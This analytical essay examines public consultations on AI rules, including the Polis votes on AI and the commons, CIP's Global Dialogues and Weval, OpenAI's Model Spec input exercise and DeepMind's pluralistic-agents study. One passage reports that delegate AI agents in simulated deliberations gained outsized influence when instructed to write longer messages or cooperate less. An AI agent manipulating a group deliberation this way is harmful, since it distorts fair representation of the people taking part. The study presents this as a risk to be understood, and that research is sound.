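Accounts of the summit also disagree about where its best-known result came from. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* credits the assembly with seven principles for regulating generative AI. Creative Commons' *Making AI Work for Creators and the Commons* (2023) instead credits a separate workshop on the eve of the summit and conversations in the following days. Open Future's *Creative Commons Global Summit 2023* (2023) counts thirty legal scholars, experts and activists at that workshop.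 Nobody had yet voted on the principles.

### A wider vote on the seven principles

Creative Commons then helped organize that vote with the European think tank Open Future and the Colombian organization Fundación Karisma. Over about five weeks in February and March 2024, 265 people from more than 40 countries cast 13,327 votes on 140 statements. *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons* (Hong and Tarkowski, 2024) reports that the organizers wrote 23 of the statements and accepted 117 of the 188 that participants submitted. Three organizations that work on open knowledge and digital rights served as the committed audience.

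Five of the eight statements, or four of the seven principles, had more than 80% support. Hong and Tarkowski incorrectly count five of seven principles, because the organizers had split the seventh principle into two statements. Shortening the principles for Polis also changed what some of them meant.

| Principle from the 2023 workshop | Change in the Polis statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can study existing works to create new ones, including with machines | Machines left out | 95% |
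| 2. Creators can express preferences about AI training, with opt-out as the legal ceiling | Opt-out left out | 83% |
| 3. Protect other rights, such as data protection, probably outside copyright law | Legal route left out | 90% |
| 4. Give traditional knowledge special attention, including ways for communities to authorize its use | Use made subject to authorization | 61% |
| 5. Allow training on copyrighted works for noncommercial public purposes, including research and education | Research and education left out | 48% |
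| 6. Share the benefits with contributors to the commons | "Should" became "must" | 77% |
| 7. Invest public money in computing and in training data | Split into two statements | 88% and 87% |

The change to the second principle matters most. Under the original, the law could let creators refuse to have their work used for training, but could not require developers to ask permission first. Creators' organizations that want a permission rule would reject this but could agree with the Polis version, which says only that "we should define ways" for creators to express their preferences. The 83% agreement is therefore not evidence of support for limiting the law to an opt-out.

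There is some reason to think the ceiling would have done badly. Hong and Tarkowski report that the two opinion groups took opposite sides on a proposal to bar AI training on "All rights reserved" works without an explicit license, which amounts to a permission rule. The group that generally opposed using copyright this way was much smaller.

Similarly, the 95% agreement on the first principle was with a statement about people studying existing works, which hardly anyone in an open-knowledge movement would oppose. The contested question was whether software may do the same on their behalf. The Polis statement for the fourth principle demanded more than the original had, which may have lowered its support.

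Hong and Tarkowski call the 48% support for noncommercial training a "major shift", since open-access campaigners have long sought such copyright exceptions. Only 16% disagreed and 34% were unsure, so three in four of those who took a side agreed. But there was no earlier vote to compare this with. The safer reading is that many participants hadn't made up their minds, although the four Moat Protectors were the only group in Mexico City to have backed the same idea.

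Polis sorted 211 of the participants into two groups. The Interventionists (74%, or 155 people) saw generative AI as exploiting creators and favored more regulation. The Regulatory Skeptics (26%, or 56 people) were more hopeful about AI and thought copyright was the wrong tool for controlling it. Skeptics made up 29% of activists, 29% of creators and 23% of the stewards of collections, although the organizers had expected these groups to vote differently. Expertise made more difference, with Skeptics making up about half of the self-described AI experts and a fifth of those who claimed only some understanding.

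Both groups wanted public investment in AI. 72% of participants also rejected the idea that any restriction on sharing goes against the spirit of "open". This second result is more interesting than the support for most of the principles, because some in the movement had held the view that participants rejected.

Hong and Tarkowski warn that the results are not demographically representative, that few people outside Europe and North America took part, and that participants seldom returned to vote on new statements. They had both group and background data for only 172 people. They describe the national samples as too small for a meaningful regional analysis, yet list differences between North America and the rest of the world among their four main conclusions. That conclusion is less well supported than their warning about sample size. Experts who helped to interpret the votes wanted to know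 people's reasons, which Polis had not collected. Open Future had promised to finish with a refined set of principles, but the report only suggests that two may need revision and reprints all seven unchanged.

### Polis 2.0 and Americans' views on AI

*Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, an undated set of slides by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, presents results from a larger study that used Polis 2.0, a newer version of the software. The organizers used quotas for characteristics such as gender, region and income to recruit over 1,000 Americans, but the sample had slightly too many Democrats and too few people under 25. Participants cast 87,317 votes, about 77 each, and wrote about 1,000 statements, in addition to about 150 from the organizers.

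Participants cast many votes, but 77 votes cover only about 7% of 1,150 statements. The table below compares this coverage with that of the other Polis votes. Its last column estimates how many statements two participants would both have voted on if the software had chosen statements at random.

| Consultation | Votes per person | Share of statements | Statements in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2023 | 21 | 17% | 4 |
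| Creative Commons | 24 | 73% | 18 |
| Open Future | 50 | 36% | 18 |
| Polis 2.0 | 77 | 7% | 5 |

The American participants voted more than the other groups, but any two of them had typically voted on only about five of the same statements. Polis estimates whether two people think alike from those shared votes and from patterns in other people's votes. If the new version replaces missing votes with averages, as the original did, then averages make up 93% of the table used to draw the map. To compensate for the missing votes, the original software would also move a typical participant almost four times as far from the center, which would multiply any error in that person's position by the same factor.

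This affects the overall pattern less than it affects the placement of individuals. With 87,000 votes, the software can probably find the main line of disagreement. Its placement of people near the middle is much less reliable, so the sizes of the two groups, 773 and 273, are less exact than they look. The larger group was very interested in regulating AI. The smaller one was more optimistic about AI, a bit more worried about government overreach and somewhat more Republican.

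Estimates for single statements are even less reliable. The average statement received about 76 votes, of which roughly 20 would have come from the smaller group. If 70% of 20 randomly chosen people agree with a statement, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

The broad findings are still believable. Both groups wanted social media to label AI-made posts, worried about deepfakes, and supported accountability and oversight for AI. Many participants made similar points in different words, so these themes don't depend on a single thinly covered statement. A separate July 2025 survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also found overwhelming support in both parties for two regulations on deepfakes.

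The slides also include part of a "consensus statement" on jobs, written as if by a single group. In it, "we" accept that some people will lose their jobs to AI, and believe that companies replacing workers should retrain them or give them fair severance. Numbers in the text refer to the participants' statements behind each claim. Kroner Dale and colleagues do not say in the slides whether a person or a language model wrote it.

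The numbers let a reader check that somebody wrote each underlying statement, but not that anyone agreed with the combination. The excerpt draws on six statements. With voting this sparse, only about five people would have voted on any given pair, and probably nobody voted on all six. Whoever joined the statements together added the "we", along with words such as "though" and "while", which make connections that no participant approved.

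A language model would make this harder to check, because it can write a fluent summary with wrong details, as Claude did in Recursive Public. Organizers could test a consensus text by having both groups vote on the finished version as a new statement.

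## What CIP and the AI companies have done with public input since 2024

The first Alignment Assemblies were separate events, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had to find a partner, a question and participants for each one. *2024* (2024), CIP's review of that year, presents scaling up this model as the next task. CIP then built Global Dialogues, a recurring international consultation, and Weval, a system for testing AI models. Meanwhile, OpenAI began consulting the public on its own.

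### Global Dialogues

CIP runs Global Dialogues on Remesh, a platform for structured conversations with large groups, and recruits participants through Prolific, a service that finds people for online studies. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. Each round repeats some questions to track changes, presents specific scenarios and includes questions from outside organizations. As on Polis, participants can react to one another's answers. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that when CIP asked what had made an AI seem conscious or understanding, 49 people agreed with the answer that it "started slowly changing its tone".

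The program began in earnest in February 2025. *Democracy and AI* (2025), from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports six dialogues that year, with more than 10,000 participants across more than 70 countries. In 2026 CIP published results on mental health, on sharing the wealth from AI (1,041 people in 64 countries) and on AI's role in democracy (1,103 people in 69 countries).

Rounds of this size give some information about the whole pool but little about any one country, since 1,041 people in 64 countries is an average of about 16 per country. Six such rounds would total only about 6,000 people, so either some of the 2025 rounds were much larger or CIP's total includes other participants.

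CIP describes the answers as considered judgments that people reach after encountering tradeoffs and disagreement. People have at most an hour to do this, which is short, and some results look sensitive to the question. Agnew reports that 37% of people think AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. CIP reports 58% when the comparison is with local elected representatives. The wording or the round may explain the difference, but a policymaker would see a majority only in the second figure.

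### Turning public criteria into tests

CIP built Weval because a company can't directly apply a survey result to a model. A Weval evaluation consists of prompts for the model and criteria for judging its answers. A hypothetical prompt is "Do minimum wages reduce employment?", with the criterion that the answer include the main evidence on both sides. A developer can run the same evaluation before and after retraining.

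The Collective Intelligence Project used this approach to define political bias, reasoning that no expert definition would satisfy all sides. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives identified shared principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and CIP reports "over 70% consensus across political groups".

That figure is reassuring only if each group reached 70%. With three groups of equal size, support of 90% among liberals, 90% among moderates and 30% among conservatives also averages 70%, but a definition of bias that most conservatives reject would defeat the purpose of the exercise. Polis multiplies the groups' shares, which would give about 0.24 here, against 0.34 for a criterion with 70% support in every group.

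Grading is also difficult. If every criterion applied to every prompt, testing one model would take 42,800 judgments, too many to make by hand each time. Language models can do the grading, but CIP has warned that their grading is fragile and prone to bias.

In several other Weval projects, specialists and local organizations shaped the tests, rather than a public vote. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and civic groups there found that most models gave generic answers to practical questions about voting, often even when the prompt supplied local context. In India, 20 medical professionals reviewed the questions for a three-language test on maternal health. CIP returned to wider consultation for a test on free expression, described in October 2026, which it built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

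### Who confirms the influence

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) claims that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It also claims that Weval influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025. CIP does not identify any model that changed or any release that a company reconsidered.

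The evidence is firmer for one small effect of Collective Constitutional AI, the earlier experiment with Anthropic. The company used one of the public's 75 principles to train a model it released, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025).

### Community Models

CIP adapted the Anthropic experiment for smaller groups in a project called Community Models, which it described in November 2025. Members of a community use Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, and the software keeps only those with high support in every opinion group. According to CIP's *Community Models*, the chatbot then checks each question against the resulting constitution, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the principles and revises it. The method shapes answers at the time of use, so a community doesn't need to retrain a model.

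The Collective Intelligence Project describes trials with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison terms. The last group wanted the chatbot to recommend talking to a lawyer before talking to a parole officer, because standard advice could put them at risk. CIP thought outside experts were unlikely to have identified this need.

All three communities finished their constitutions, but their members made little use of the chatbots afterwards. CIP concluded that someone using a personal assistant can simply tell it what they want. It now considers collective rules more useful where individuals can't control the system, such as when a school district gives thousands of students an AI tutor. Participants also found it easier to agree that a chatbot should "be fair" than to say how fairness would change its answers.

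### OpenAI asks about the Model Spec

OpenAI makes rules for far more users. Since 2024 it has published a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, says that early insights from pilot studies with around 1,000 people led to some revisions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, from August 2025, gives a full account of a further exercise.

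OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. Each participant considered 5 to 20 prompts rather than the Spec itself. OpenAI had selected prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. It supplied four answers to each, three meant to represent different opinions and one from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

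OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and instructed it to rank the same answers according to the Spec. This "Model Spec Ranker" agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Four answers form six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, a random ranking would score 50%, and a score of 80% means that the model and a participant typically disagreed on one of the six pairs. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

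The 80% does not measure public approval of the Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on human preference data, and acknowledges that this training probably affects how the model interprets the rules. The model might therefore rank answers much as people do even where the Spec is vague. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec.

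OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher recognized from one conversation that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response as the number of participants grows.

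OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that individual rankings could not reveal. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also conceded that a process with many automated parts might not be legitimate enough.

Two summaries of OpenAI's post, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on the main decisions.

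| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever its subject | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work |

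The adopted text applies the permission even to content about a specific politician, party or campaign, but keeps the ban on exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. OwnYourAI notes that, on erotica, participants supported something OpenAI had already intended to allow. Only the proposal on tailored content challenged a policy the company wanted to keep, and the company's view prevailed.

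OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) attributes many of the changes to the Model Spec since its first version to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments gives final approval.

That October, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and treat those their work affects with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company revised the Spec because models are becoming more capable and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets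 its boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them. It is unclear whether any public consultation influenced the choice of values.

### Agents that deliberate for people

Participants in OpenAI's exercise worked alone and judged answers without hearing other views. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind study, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tried to add discussion without taking up more of people's time. In their method, an AI agent interviews each person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A separate AI system drafts the policy.

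The researchers first ran 1,000 simulated deliberations in which agents wrote policy statements for invented people. The agents agreed so readily that every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round, so the researchers had them divide a budget among four priorities instead, where more money for one meant less for another.

They then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three processes in random order. In one, the participant debated with four AI agents. In another, an agent debated on the participant's behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and then wrote the policy. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for debating directly, 6.9 for debating through an agent and 6.1 for the interview, and most participants preferred taking part themselves.

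Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants completed after each process. By the same calculation, the direct comparison at the end of the study gives 58%, and ratings during the processes give only 40%. The study can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly, because no participant debated with other humans. When the researchers asked people to imagine that alternative, they split evenly.

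The main risk appeared in a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated deliberations. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to its persona's preference:

```
similarity = 100 − ½ × sum of the absolute differences
             between the two budgets, in percentage points
```

If someone wants to split a budget 40/30/20/10 among four priorities and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later. Influence varied by model too, and Claude Opus 5 had the most of the five. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain an advantage unrelated to the merits of their views. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately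 or extremely worried about such manipulation. On Polis, a vote counts the same however long the voter's own statements are.

Anthis and colleagues see a use for agents in discussions of technical or confidential matters that companies can't open to the public. But people would not be able to check how their agents had used confidential information.

### How much power the public received

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework classifies consultations by how much power an authority, such as a company or government, hands over.

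| Level | Role of the public process |
|---|---|
| L0 | None; the authority decides alone |
| L1 | Informs a decision that the authority makes |
| L2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| L3 | Produces a binding decision, provided it is feasible |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under set conditions, such as before a model's release |
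| L5 | Also decides when and how public processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1, along with Meta's Community Forums, in which a representative group advises the company on AI. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also belongs at L1, because OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt, without setting out in advance its grounds for rejecting suggestions. Global Dialogues and Weval also reach L1 when an institution uses their results, since the institution does not have to follow them. The DeepMind budgets were an experimental task and did not inform any decision.

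Community Models came closest to L3, because a rule fixed in advance determined which principles went into the chatbot. The communities therefore had more power than participants in the other projects, but the chatbot was the least important of the systems, and even the communities' own members seldom used it.

### Advisory or binding

Critics of advisory consultation object that a company can ask only convenient questions and ignore inconvenient answers. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) instead favors a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI labs and national governments. Defenders can reply that advisory input has changed a clause in the Model Spec, contributed a principle to a released Claude model and produced tests that anyone can apply. These effects are real but small, and the clearest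 of them suited the company anyway.

Still, OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. A user who wants a persuasive message may like the result, but the people it targets have no say. Participants had ranked individual answers without considering what would happen if campaigns produced millions of such messages. In Taiwan's 2024 assembly, support for disclosing platforms' algorithms fell by 27 points after discussion. A company that bound itself to first reactions could therefore adopt a rule that the same people would later reject. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to higher levels when participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative.

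That supports a better process more than an unlimited veto. At L2, OpenAI could have announced beforehand that it would reject any change that raised the risk of mass manipulation. It could then have refused the same proposal, and outsiders could have checked the refusal against the rule. Companies can also bind themselves. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues rate these decisions at L4, although they note that the board was not designed to represent the public.

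Another objection is that people should choose their own AI settings instead of living with a majority's preferences. Ovadya and colleagues largely agree, but make exceptions for choices that affect others and for systems that people can't easily leave. The disappointing use of Community Models supports individual choice in general, but tailored political messages are a clear case for an exception.

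Public input might also slow developers down, which could put careful developers at a disadvantage if their rivals don't consult anyone. Ovadya and colleagues address a version of this worry, that democratic countries would fall behind undemocratic ones. They reply that consultation doesn't have to be slow, that it demonstrates the values those countries want to protect, and that better decisions may speed up innovation. Agnew argues that participation must be fast and easy, and CIP has aimed to hold a round of Global Dialogues every two months.

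This is a reasonable answer for advisory input, which a company can collect while it continues to build. It is weaker for an L4 process that must finish before each release, because a developer that agreed to one on its own would be the only one delayed. Ovadya and colleagues suggest applying democratic processes to regulators as well, whose rules could bind competitors equally. Landemore sees the power to slow development as a reason to hold an assembly.
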